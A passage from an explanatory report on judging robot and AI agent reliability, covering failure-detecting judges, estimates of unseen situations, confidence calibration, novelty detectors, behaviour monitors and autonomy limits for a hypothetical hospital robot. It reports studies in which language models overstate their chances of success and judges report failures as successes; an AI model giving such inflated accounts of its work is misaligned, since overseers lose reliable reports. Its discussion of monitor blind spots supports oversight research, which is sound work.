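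Some failures are never recorded as failures. Suppose the hospital robot leaves a blood sample on a warm shelf. The laboratory gets an odd result and repeats the test, but nobody connects the problem with the robot, so the task stays in the log as a success.

Automatic judges could check more outcomes than people can, but they also miss failures. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 AI models on whether they could tell from visual records if a robot's attempt had succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a model judges correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model reached 0.77. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether two parts touch, no model exceeded 0.60. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to report success, and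 a failure reported as a success inflates a trust score.

The judges also had trouble with unfamiliar inputs. The models that developers had fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Navasardyan and colleagues could compare five of the fine-tuned models with their original versions, and all five did worse than the originals. Training on one collection of failures apparently did not help the models detect failures in others.

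### Unfamiliar to the model or to the record

An input can be unfamiliar because the model's training data contained nothing like it, because nobody has scored the system on anything like it, or for both reasons.

Suppose the hospital has a mirrored wall outside its pharmacy, and the wall is unfamiliar to the robot's model because the training data contained no mirrors. The robot has passed the wall on 150 deliveries with only one intervention, which gives a lower bound of about 97% on the rate at which it passes without intervention. The hospital therefore has good evidence about how the robot handles the wall, despite the gap in its training data.

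Now suppose the hospital opens a children's ward. The developers trained the model on thousands of images from children's wards elsewhere, so toys on the floor are familiar inputs. But the robot has never made a delivery in this ward, so the hospital's record contains no evidence that it can. It may well succeed, but the hospital would need the developers' tests or supervised trips to justify letting it try.

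The two gaps need different remedies. A few weeks of supervised deliveries would fill the gap in the robot's record for the children's ward. If the robot kept crashing into the mirror, more deliveries would only document the problem, and the developers would have to retrain the model or keep the robot away from it. A novelty detector also has to compare inputs with either the training data or the robot's record. If it used the training data, it would keep flagging the mirror and might ignore the new ward.

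The flooded corridor is unfamiliar in both ways. The case of Waymo's cars and school buses is closer to the children's ward, except that the cars had encountered many buses and those encounters had not been scored.

### Estimating how often something new will appear

Nobody can list every situation that is missing from a record, but it is possible to estimate how often one will occur. The method, called the Good-Turing estimate, goes back to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). It requires someone to sort the logged tasks into kinds. If f₁ is the number of kinds that occurred exactly once in n tasks, then

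chance that the next task is of an unseen kind ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose a robot has made 400 deliveries, and 6 kinds of situation, such as a fire drill and a corridor blocked by a bed, occurred exactly once each. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next delivery involves a new kind of situation is 6/400, or 1.5%.

This works because each delivery in the log can be compared with the other 399. Its kind is missing from the others only if that kind occurred exactly once, which is true of 6 of the 400 deliveries, or 1.5%. The next delivery has about the same chance of being a new kind if it comes from the same mix of situations.

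The same reasoning works in symbols. If kind k makes up a share pₖ of all deliveries, the expected value of f₁/n is the sum over all kinds of

pₖ · (1 − pₖ)ⁿ⁻¹

Each term is the chance that one delivery is of kind k and the other n − 1 are not. The estimate therefore describes a record one delivery shorter than the real one, so it is slightly too high on average. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that this bias falls in proportion to 1/n. Chance matters more than the bias here, because with only six such kinds the true figure could easily be half or twice the estimate.

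#### The effect on failures

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, use this kind of estimate to split a system's accuracy in two. If B is the share of future cases that the data barely cover, then

overall accuracy = (1 − B) · accuracy on covered cases + B · accuracy on the rest

For the robot, B is 1.5%. If half of the deliveries of unseen kinds fail, they add 0.75 failures per 100 deliveries to the 2 observed. Unseen kinds would then account for more than a quarter of all failures, though they make up only 1.5% of deliveries.

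That sum assumes that the 2 observed failures come from familiar situations. But each of the 6 rare kinds was also new when the robot first encountered it. If half of such encounters fail, about 3 of the robot's 8 interventions probably happened on those deliveries, so adding the full 0.75 counts some failures twice. The hospital can check this in the log. Adding the full 0.75 is appropriate if the 6 deliveries went well only because a porter happened to be there to help.

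#### The choice of kinds

The estimate also depends on how finely people divide situations. If every trip is classed simply as "a delivery", f₁ and the estimate are both zero, and no later trip can count as new. If people also distinguish trips by the minute, the load and the position of every trolley, each trip is unique and the estimate is 100%.

Pal and colleagues show this effect with data from motion sensors worn during everyday activities. Sorting the data by activity gave 14 kinds. Sorting it also by sensor tilt and movement intensity gave 78, and a larger share of the data then belonged to kinds with few examples. When they divided another motion dataset still more finely, about 95% of the data belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. They found the same percentage in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and conclude that poor coverage is a general property of deployed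 systems. The matching percentages are weak evidence for that, because they chose how finely to divide both datasets. For a trust score, the useful divisions are those that change the chance of failure, such as whether the floor is wet, which may not include the colour of the walls.

#### When the environment changes

Good-Turing assumes that every task is an independent draw from one fixed mix of situations. It can account for rare events that were always possible, but not for a change in how often they happen.

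*Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic in December 2025, when a power failure in San Francisco switched off traffic lights. A car might normally meet a dark traffic light only rarely, but during the power cut dark lights were common and many cars met them at the same time. An estimate of how often cars would meet dark lights, based on the previous month's trips, would have been far too low, however many trips it used.

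A burst pipe makes the hospital's estimate outdated in the same way. The day before, the chance of meeting a flooded corridor is tiny. Afterwards, it is close to 100% on that route, but the estimate from the log is still 1.5%. The hospital would have to learn of the change from something other than the log.

### Whether confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs

The system's confidence is an obvious candidate for setting its autonomy, because it is available before the correct answer is known. In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle tested whether a robot could use confidence to decide when to defer. Their model recognises what a person is doing from video, motion sensors or gaze direction.

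| Dataset | Activities | Model's accuracy | Accuracy at which confidence became useful | AUROC for unseen activities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EGO4D | 7 | 63.5% | About 58% | 0.35 |
| iAssist | 8 | 96.5% | About 70% | 0.49 |
| GTEA | 20 | 46% | About 33% | 0.42 |

The study compared seven measures of uncertainty. Four come directly from the model's output probabilities, such as the gap between the two most likely answers. Two come from running the model 30 times with different random parts switched off. The last combines three separately trained models.

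#### Familiar activities

Gaus and colleagues trained models on between 5% and 70% of the data to find out how accurate a model must be before its confidence is informative. In the least accurate models, uncertainty was only weakly related to errors, and the relation varied between training runs. It became consistently positive and stable at the accuracies in the table, which differ too much between tasks for engineers to apply one to a new task.

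Above those levels, the choice of measure made little difference. On EGO4D, the rank correlation between uncertainty and errors was 0.26 to 0.30 for all seven measures. When the researchers set the thresholds so that each measure triggered action equally often, the measures almost always triggered it in the same cases. The choice of threshold mattered much more. Switching between two of the measures changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, whereas acting only on the most confident tenth of answers cut the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%, though that still left about one in five of those answers wrong.

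A simulated robot showed the same pattern. It had to go left, straight or right through a passage, and a wrong choice could cause a collision. As the researchers loosened the threshold, the collision rate rose from 7.2% to 35.2%. When the robot acted alone 40% of the time, four of the measures they compared gave nearly equal collision rates. The researchers assigned the seven activities to the three directions arbitrarily, so the test shows the consequences of acting or deferring but not how well a real robot would navigate.

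Confidence also helped to show which answers were likely to be wrong when the videos had up to half of their frames removed, their frames shuffled or noise added. The rank correlation stayed at about 0.30 on average across the datasets. These corrupted videos still showed activities familiar to the model.

#### Activities the model had never seen

The result was very different when Gaus and colleagues left a fifth of the activities out of training and tested whether the model's uncertainty could identify them. They measured this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that the model is more uncertain about a random input from an unseen activity than about a random input from a familiar one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

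All three AUROCs were below 0.5. On EGO4D, the AUROC of 0.35 means the model was usually more confident about an unseen activity than about a familiar one. It gave its top answer an average probability of 73.8% for unseen activities and 66.3% for familiar ones. On iAssist, the figures were 98.9% and 98.5%, so a confidence threshold would have let nearly all the unseen activities through.

The cause lies partly in how the model produces its probabilities. It gives each known activity a score zₖ and converts the scores with a formula called softmax:

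pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K))

The probabilities over the K known activities always add up to 1, so none is left for "something else". They depend only on the differences between the activities' scores. With two known activities, scores of 9 and 5 give the first a probability of 98.2%, and so do scores of 1 and −3. An input that matches nothing well can therefore produce the same confidence as a near-perfect match.

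An unseen activity may also resemble one known activity more than any other. A model that has learned "pouring" but not "watering a plant" may label watering as pouring with high confidence. It can be less confident on familiar inputs, because several known activities may look alike. On EGO4D, the model was wrong about more than a third of the familiar inputs, so some doubt about them was warranted.

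Confidence may still fall when an input looks very different from the training data, even if it stays high when the differences are subtler. When Gaus and colleagues left out the rarest activities on EGO4D instead of a random selection, the AUROC rose to 0.67. They attribute this to the rare activities being less like the others. The hospital robot might therefore hesitate before deep brown water but mistake a thin, clear film of water for a polished floor.

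With an AUROC of 0.67, a third of pairs are still ranked in the wrong order. Treating high confidence as the warning sign would not solve the problem, because it would raise the AUROC from 0.35 to 0.65 for the random selection but lower it from 0.67 to 0.33 for the rare activities. The exact figures are uncertain, since a fifth of seven or eight activities is only one or two.

### Language models' predictions of their own success

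Large language models are trained on far more varied data than an activity recogniser, and they can estimate their chances of success in words. Whether those estimates are useful depends on calibration and discrimination, which are easy to confuse. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it completes about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. Discrimination, measured by the AUROC, is whether it gives higher chances to the tasks it completes than to those it fails.

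*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models from three families could predict which of 1,140 programming tasks they would solve. All were overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models were improving. On longer tasks, several models became more overconfident as they worked.

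The researchers also offered the models work contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure, chosen so that each model could complete half of them. After up to eight contracts, including any failures, every model still predicted success more than half the time on average. Some learned to accept fewer contracts and made more money. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, so most of their losses came from estimates that were too high.

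Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found a larger gap between predicted and actual success on 100 harder programming tasks. They tested three leading models, which newer ones have since replaced. Each model reviewed finished work by an agent built on the same model and predicted how likely it was to have succeeded. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success when the true rate was 35%, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% when it was 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% when it was 27%. The AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.58. It tended to be slightly higher when the models made their predictions before work on the task began, but with 100 tasks that difference could be chance.

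Kaddour and colleagues almost eliminated GPT's calibration error by rescaling its predictions to match known outcomes. The predictions became accurate on average, but their discrimination didn't change, so they still gave little indication of which tasks would fail. Rescaling also needs labelled outcomes from similar tasks, so it isn't guaranteed to work on a new kind of task.

Testing models on harder tasks gives some idea of how reliable their predictions are on unfamiliar work. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on two sets of command-line tasks. On the harder set, every model lowered its predictions, but by less than its success rate fell. For example, the small model Qwen3.5-9B's success rate fell by about 20 percentage points and its average prediction by about 17. Its overconfidence, the gap between predicted and actual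 success, therefore grew from 38 to 41 points, while that of the much stronger GLM-5.2 grew from 13 to 15. On one task, both models predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

These models partly detected that the tasks were harder. But a task's actual or apparent difficulty doesn't establish whether it is familiar, so the test is only indirect evidence about novelty. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which models were especially poor at predicting a task's difficulty when it was hard or unlike their training data. Even models with useful information about their chances of success often failed to act on it.

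### Robot foundation models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) found that confidence often did not match success. They describe their work as the first study of calibration in such models.

*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) measured whether the confidence of one such model, OpenVLA, could separate failures from successes on ten simulated household tasks. The AUROC was 0.45, slightly worse than chance. Godwin then trained the model on pairs of moments from successful and failed attempts at the same task, to make it more confident during the successful ones. This raised the AUROC to 0.74, but the model completed 55% of the test tasks, down from 58%. A linear classifier that read the original model's internal features reached 0.64 without changing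 how the robot behaved. The test was too small to show that the retrained model was better. Godwin did not test either method in new environments.

The strongest positive result, from *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), also uses internal features. The method estimates how often similar moments occurred in successful demonstrations. It assigns each moment in the demonstrations a random list of +1s and −1s and trains a small network to predict the list. The network can learn the list exactly for a moment that occurred once, but for n similar moments its best prediction is the average of their n lists, and the expected square of each entry is 1/n. Large outputs therefore indicate that the demonstrations contained few similar moments. Like Good-Turing estimation, the method counts rare cases, but it doesn't require anyone to define the kinds of cases.

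A second step uses attempts with known outcomes to convert this measure into a probability of success. On standard simulated tasks, this probability separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.876. Letting an expert briefly take control in the riskiest 10% of attempts raised the success rate from 88.7% to 94.7%, while doing so in a random 9% raised it only to 89.7%. However, Huang and colleagues identified the riskiest attempts from complete recordings, which a robot would not have while working.

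The evidence from a physical robot is weaker. The method's error was measured over 151 attempts at three tasks, as the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome. On all three tasks, the error would have been slightly lower if every prediction had simply been the robot's eventual success rate on that task. In towel folding, for example, half the attempts succeeded, so always predicting 50% would have given an error of 0.25, while the method's error was 0.271.

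Huang and colleagues also changed the objects, layout, lighting and camera position in simulation, and the predictions remained accurate on average. But before each test, they refitted the conversion to probabilities using labelled successes and failures from the changed setting. The experiment therefore shows that confidence scores can be adjusted once such outcomes are available, but it does not show that they are reliable the first time a robot encounters unfamiliar conditions, such as a flood. Even after refitting, one of the two models still had high prediction errors when the lighting or instructions changed, which they attribute to a few cases where the model was confident but failed.

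## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and limiting autonomy in response

The hospital robot's confidence may stay high in a flooded corridor, so the hospital needs a separate warning that the scene is unfamiliar. A novelty detector can provide one, but the hospital still has to decide how much an alarm should limit the robot's autonomy.

Designers have to decide which kinds of gap a detector should find. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of software that recognises traffic signs on European roads. A Chinese sign lies outside the conditions the software was designed for. A rare European sign lies within those conditions, but the training data contain few examples of it. The software may also fail to learn a sign that the data cover well, because of how the engineers trained it. A detector that compares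 inputs with the training data has no basis for flagging that last sign, so only the record of outcomes would reveal the problem.

### Comparing inputs with past data

The most direct method measures how far an input is from past ones. To compare images, engineers run each one through a neural network and keep its features, a list of numbers that describes the content. Features work better than raw pixels, nearly all of which change when the camera moves slightly. Similar scenes have similar features, so the distance from a new image's features to the nearest few on file can serve as a novelty score. A corridor full of brown water should be far from all 400 dry ones.

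A large distance shows that a scene is unusual, but the robot may still cope with it. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, tested three detectors of this kind on simulated robots that had to close a box. The robots succeeded in 41% of attempts on boxes of unfamiliar sizes, and all three detectors raised an alarm on every one of those successes. These count as false alarms if a detector is meant to predict failure, but not if it is meant to detect when the record no longer applies.

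#### Reconstruction error

Another approach trains a network to compress normal data and rebuild it. The network should rebuild familiar inputs accurately and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the novelty score. The method fails when an unfamiliar input consists of familiar parts that the network can rebuild well.

*Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to forecasts. Its detector, ODiSAR, predicts a robot's upcoming movements and then tries to reconstruct that prediction, so it can raise an alarm before a problem occurs. It also repeats the forecast with different random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the results vary. The alarm threshold for each measure is its average on normal data plus, for example, three standard deviations.

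Isaku and colleagues tested ODiSAR on a simulated ferry in wind, waves and currents, and on an office robot with noise in its position readings. The AUROC reached 0.98 for the ferry and 0.96 for the robot. These results are strong, but they cover only disturbances that the researchers chose.

#### Conformal p-values

Distances and reconstruction errors have no natural scale, so it is hard to know how large a score should trigger an alarm. A conformal p-value solves this by ranking the new score among the scores of n normal inputs that the engineers did not use to build the detector:

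p = (1 + number of those inputs with a score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If the hospital sets aside 199 ordinary deliveries and only one of them has a novelty score at least as high as the present delivery's, then p = 2/200, or 1%. If the present delivery comes from the same mix as the other 199, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 200. An alarm that sounds when p is 5% or less therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, whatever method produced the scores.

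The guarantee doesn't cover the detection rate. If the novelty score were a random number, the false-alarm rate would still be 5%, but the detector would catch only 5% of unfamiliar inputs.

#### Drift over time

Some changes are too small to notice in any single input. If the hospital fits dimmer bulbs, every image becomes slightly darker but none looks strange. Drift tests therefore compare a window of recent inputs with earlier ones. One simple version counts low p-values. In normal conditions, about 5 of every 100 deliveries should have a p-value of 5% or less, so 15 in the last 100 would be strong evidence of a change. The robot needs five days to make 100 deliveries, so this test is far too slow to detect a burst pipe.

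Drift in the inputs doesn't always make a system less reliable. Hodge and colleagues describe covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. This happens when engineers train a vision model on daytime images and then use it at night. It is harder to detect the opposite change, in which the inputs stay the same but the right answer changes. If a hospital turns a storeroom into an isolation ward, the door may look the same even though a robot must no longer go through it.

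### Checking assumptions

Engineers can also list the assumptions the robot's software makes and check them directly. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, did this for a simulated robot that had to reach its charger before a deadline. Its mapping software assumed a clear camera image, its route planner assumed nothing else moved, and its controller assumed the wheels would drive it straight. Small programs checked these and other assumptions throughout the run.

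The robot then looked for past moments with a similar pattern of checks and used them to correct its plan:

expected total time = time so far + planned remaining time × slowdown

The slowdown is the ratio of actual to planned remaining time in the similar cases. The predicted chance of success is the share of those cases, weighted by similarity, that imply the robot will meet its deadline. When the researchers added camera noise after 60 seconds, the prediction fell immediately. A version that used only the robot's progress took much longer to react, because the first minute had gone well.

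These checks can detect a fault before it affects the work, but they take a lot of effort to write. The robot's navigation software had about 1,100 lines of code, while the self-assessment needed over 2,700. The checks can also fail. In a test with a real robot arm, a person moved a block each time the arm reached for it. The program meant to detect movement didn't work properly, so the version that relied on assumption checks kept predicting success. The version that tracked progress detected that failure was likely within 30 to 40 seconds.

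### Monitoring the robot's behaviour

Sentinel, a monitor that Agia describes, tracks the robot's actions instead of its sensor input. It was designed for robots whose movements come from a generative model, which can produce several different plans for the same scene. Such a robot plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. The overlapping parts should broadly agree when the robot is handling the situation well, but may keep changing when it is not.

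Comparing single plans would cause false alarms, because a robot can reasonably pass an obstacle on either side. Sentinel therefore draws a batch of plans at each step and measures the statistical distance D between one batch and the next over the movements they share. It adds up the distances as the run continues:

inconsistency after j comparisons = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dⱼ

STAC, the part of Sentinel described here, sounds an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, which Agia set at the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs. STAC can't detect a robot that steadily does the wrong thing, such as putting an object in the wrong place. For those failures, Sentinel sends a vision-language model video of the run, a description of the task and the time limit, and asks whether the robot is making progress. In the tests, GPT-4o took about 14 seconds to answer, which is acceptable for a stalled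 robot but too slow for one about to hit something.

| Test | Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms on successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closing a box, mostly erratic failures | STAC | 99% | 6% |
| Closing a box, mostly erratic failures | Sentinel | 100% | 13% |
| Pushing a real chair | STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Pushing a real chair | Vision-language model | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
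| Pushing a real chair | Sentinel | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

When the boxes were unfamiliar, STAC raised false alarms on 7% of successful runs, compared with 100% for the detectors that measured distance in feature space. In simulations where robots mostly failed by steadily doing the wrong thing, STAC caught 44% of failures. Sentinel caught 93%, but its false alarm rate was 7 points higher.

The chair results come from a small test. Detecting all 10 failures gives a lower bound of only 76% on the detection rate, using the Beta formula. Agia also set STAC's threshold for this task from 10 successful runs. By the ranking argument behind conformal p-values, 10 runs can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11.

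Sentinel detects failures as they happen but does not predict them. For example, if the hospital robot mistook clear water for a polished floor, its plans might stay consistent with one another until its wheels slipped.

### Why no detector catches everything

For any detector that sometimes raises no alarm, there can be new situations that trigger it no more often than normal operation does. Let a(x) be the probability that the detector raises an alarm on input x, and let α be its false-alarm rate, which is the average of a(x) over normal operation. Some normal inputs must have a(x) ≤ α, because the values can't all exceed their average. If a new situation produces only inputs of that kind, the detector will raise an alarm with probability at most α.

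No detector can catch every kind of unfamiliar input, however much training data it has. If a thin film of water produces the same images as a dry, polished floor, a detector that uses only the camera must flag both or neither. A moisture sensor would separate them, but another unfamiliar condition could still produce the same readings as a familiar one on both sensors. Engineers therefore have to decide which kinds of novelty matter most for the detector to catch.

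### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1.5% of the hypothetical robot's deliveries are unfamiliar, as the Good-Turing estimate suggested, and that the detector catches 80% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. Over 1,000 deliveries, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
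| Unfamiliar deliveries | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Familiar deliveries | 49 | 936 | 985 |
| Total | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

Only about one alarm in five is real, and a much better detector wouldn't change this by much. Isaku and colleagues' results for the office robot correspond to roughly 95% detection with 5% or 6% false alarms. At those rates per delivery, about four in five alarms at the hospital would still be false. This high share of false alarms is easy to overlook in a test where unfamiliar inputs are common, and ODiSAR classed about half of the office robot's forecasts as unfamiliar.

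The alarms may still be worth acting on. If half of unfamiliar deliveries and 2% of familiar ones fail, a delivery with an alarm has about an 11% chance of failure, compared with 2% without one. Since 11% is above the 5% threshold at which this robot should ask for approval under Chow's rule, asking after each alarm saves time on average, even though most alarms are false. This assumes that staff check every alarm carefully, which is doubtful if they receive too many.

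### Four ways to respond to an alarm

Suppose the robot needs a lower bound of at least 0.95 to work alone, and the detector raises an alarm in the flooded corridor.

| Response | Effect on the robot |
| --- | --- |
| Subtract from the score | A penalty of, say, 0.03 lowers the score from 0.964 to 0.934, so the robot needs approval |
| Cap the autonomy level | The score stays at 0.964, but the robot can't go above level 1 |
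| Widen the uncertainty | The hospital recalculates the lower bound from similar deliveries only, and it falls to about 0.37 |
| Defer only this decision | A nurse decides about this corridor, and the score and level stay the same |

All four stop this robot from entering the water alone, but they fail in different ways.

#### Subtracting from the score

A fixed penalty is not based on the chance of success. A penalty of 0.03 would lower a robot's bound only from 0.99 to 0.96, and the robot would still drive into the same water, even though its extra experience also came from dry corridors. Ericsson's score for network tools has the same weakness because it subtracts points for drift, and no single penalty is large enough to end a tool's trusted status.

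Cao and colleagues' method does better by learning from past cases how much a broken assumption matters. But it failed when they damaged the simulated robot's wheel so badly that the robot drove in circles. The checks detected the problem, yet the robot still predicted that it would reach the charger in time. The damage was worse than anything in the training data, so the most similar past cases were ones in which the robot had still arrived.

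Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, added a second model that estimates whether the first model's prediction is right. One of its four inputs is the average distance to the most similar past cases, since a prediction based on distant cases should count for less. In tests on the charger task and the robot arm, the second model separated right predictions from wrong ones very well, even where the first model was much worse at separating successes from failures. But the second model also learns from past cases. It is a random forest, which can't extrapolate, so a distance far beyond those in its training data has the same effect as the largest distances within it.

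#### Capping the autonomy level

A cap avoids the problem of choosing a penalty, because no past success can offset a cap. The competence-aware planner in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) caps autonomy with a list of permitted levels. It can never choose a level that isn't on the list, however low the expected cost. Weber and Taneja's Digital Apprentice also lowers a skill's level when the agent is too uncertain about an unfamiliar input.

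A cap on autonomy works only if the robot recognises the situation it applies to. In Basich and colleagues' simulation, the robot starts with restrictions at doors and crosswalks but may work unsupervised wherever there is no obstacle. If its model has no category for floods, it could treat a flooded corridor as open floor and work there unsupervised. A safer rule would assign the lowest level of autonomy to anything the robot can't classify, but this wouldn't help if the robot mistook water for floor.

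#### Widening the uncertainty

The hospital can also recalculate the lower bound for the situation at hand, counting each past delivery according to its similarity to the present one. A weight of 1 means that a delivery counts in full and 0 means that it doesn't count. Adding up the weights of the successes gives S, adding up those of the failures gives F, and the Beta estimate becomes

Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

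Suppose two of the 400 deliveries crossed a freshly mopped floor, both successfully, and no others resemble the flood. Then S = 2 and F = 0, which gives Beta(3, 1) and a lower bound of about 0.37. The mean also falls, from 0.978 to 0.75. Both numbers correctly reflect how little evidence the hospital has about the flood, though neither is a precise forecast.

Small weights matter when the record is long:

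| How past deliveries count | Successes | Failures | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All in full | 392 | 8 | 0.964 |
| All at a weight of 0.5 | 196 | 4 | 0.955 |
| All at a weight of 0.1 | 39.2 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Only the two on mopped floors | 2 | 0 | 0.37 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

If the hospital counts every dry delivery as half similar to the flooded one, the robot still qualifies to work alone, because 400 weakly relevant cases add up to a lot of apparent evidence. The weights must therefore be close to zero for cases that differ in an important way, and the similarity measure must detect that difference. If it compares only the corridor's shape and lighting, it will rate the dry deliveries as almost identical to the flooded one, and the lower bound will stay near 0.964.

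Ou (2026), in *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning*, uses similar reasoning to decide when an AI agent may use a tool without asking. Each proposed action has a hidden value f, which represents how acceptable the supervisor finds it. The chance of approval is Φ(f), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so f = 0 means 50% and f = 2 means about 98%. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that assumes similar cases have similar values, estimates f from past approvals and refusals. For a new action, it gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the predicted chance of approval is

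Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

With a mean of 2, the prediction is 96% if σ is 0.5 but 81% if σ is 2. The gateway allows an action if the prediction is above an upper threshold, blocks it if the prediction is below a lower one, and otherwise asks the supervisor. If the upper threshold were 90%, the gateway would allow the action in the first case and ask the supervisor in the second. It also asks when an agent proposes a tool unlike any it has used, because the estimate then returns to its starting value.

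Ou tested the gateway on 1,500 decisions with a simulated supervisor and 18 tools, and repeated the simulation six times. After an initial learning period, the gateway decided 68% of cases by itself and got 97.3% of them right. A version that learned about each tool separately decided every case by itself but was right only 69% of the time. The gateway had never asked the supervisor about writing a file to a test folder, but it chose correctly 98.7% of the time for that combination because it had learned from similar actions.

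Generalising in this way is risky when similar actions have different consequences. Suppose that saving a file in one folder publishes it automatically. If the similarity measure doesn't take that into account, approvals for ordinary folders will count as evidence that saving to this one is acceptable.

The gateway also predicts what the supervisor will approve, which may differ from what will succeed. It stops requesting approval for actions once its confidence is high, so it can miss a later change in the supervisor's views. In the simulation, decisions were slightly less accurate when the gateway asked only about uncertain cases (76.5%) than when it asked about random ones (78.4%). Asking only about uncertain cases also gave less accurate decisions when the supervisor's views stayed fixed. An occasional random check could reveal that an old approval no longer holds.

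#### Deferring only this decision

The narrowest response is to pass only the current decision to a person. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes a gate that lets an AI agent use a tool only if the tool is available, its preconditions hold and every person or object in the instruction has been matched to a specific one. If a user asks the agent to email Sam and there are two Sams in the address book, the agent has to ask which one, but it can still carry out its other tasks.

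The gate doesn't help when the agent finds enough support for a wrong match. For example, if the address book contains only one Sam but the user means another, the reference may look resolved. Gates that rely on the system's confidence have a similar weakness, because confidence can be higher for unseen activities than for familiar ones.

Isaku and colleagues suggest basing the response on how certain the detector is. People could review uncertain cases, while a confident alarm could trigger an immediate change in the robot's behaviour. But in the office-robot test, ODiSAR was confident about every forecast, so none would have gone to a person for review. Isaku and colleagues see this as a possible sign of overconfidence.

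Deferral also does not change the autonomy level. A robot that asks for help at every second corridor keeps the same level as one that never asks, even though the hospital may have changed so much that the old record no longer applies.

### How long an alarm should count

The argument for limiting autonomy temporarily, without lowering the trust score, is that encountering an unfamiliar input isn't a failure. A robot that meets a flood, stops and asks for help has behaved well. Lowering its score would also favour robots that repeat one easy route over those that work in varied places.

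False alarms make a lasting penalty worse. Suppose that after an alarm, the hospital requires approval for every trip until the robot completes 50 deliveries without another. With 61 alarms per 1,000 deliveries, the chance of 50 deliveries in a row without an alarm is about 4%, so the robot would almost never work alone. Counting each alarm as a failure would have a similar result, because it would raise the apparent failure rate from 2% to about 8%.

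An unfamiliar situation is also evidence that the mix of situations in the record was incomplete or has changed. One unfamiliar delivery is weak evidence, since the hospital already expects about 15 per 1,000. A rising number is more serious. If the failure rates for familiar and unfamiliar deliveries stay the same but more than about 6% of deliveries are unfamiliar, a robot that acts alone on every delivery will fail more than 5% of the time, the most the hospital can accept without approval. A working detector raises that 6% limit, because staff take over most of the unfamiliar deliveries. But the hospital measured the detector's 80% success rate on earlier kinds of unfamiliar delivery, so it shouldn't assume the same rate for new kinds.

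Staff would notice such a rise only slowly from raw alarm counts. About 6 in every 100 deliveries set off an alarm when 1.5% are unfamiliar, and about 10 do when 6.25% are. The difference is much clearer if staff note which alarms are real. Over 200 deliveries, or ten days, they would expect two or three real alarms at the lower rate and ten at the higher rate.

A sensible rule is therefore to limit autonomy for the present input, log the outcome, and expire the record only when the rate of confirmed unfamiliar inputs stays above a chosen threshold. A flood that staff mop up by evening doesn't invalidate the record of deliveries on dry floors. How much should expire depends on what changed. If most new cases come from one source, such as the new children's ward, that ward needs its own record and the old one remains valid elsewhere. If the hospital moves to another building, most of the record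 should expire, perhaps with a small part kept as a prior.

### Gaining evidence about new situations

A robot that always defers in a new situation can never build the record of successes it needs to work there on its own. The simplest solution is to let it try while a person approves each trip or watches. Starting from a uniform prior, it needs 58 successful deliveries to the children's ward, with no failures, to reach a lower bound of 0.95 on its success rate. A single failure raises the total to about 92 deliveries. The earlier problem of careful supervisors also applies here, because a trip counts as a success only if nobody helped.

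Reversible actions make such trials safer. The robot could drive a few metres into the ward and back before it carries anything, and an AI agent could change a copy of a database before it touches the real one. These trials provide evidence only about the part of the task that the system can undo, so a robot that finds its way around the ward hasn't shown that it can hand medicine to the right nurse.

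#### Finding a missing feature

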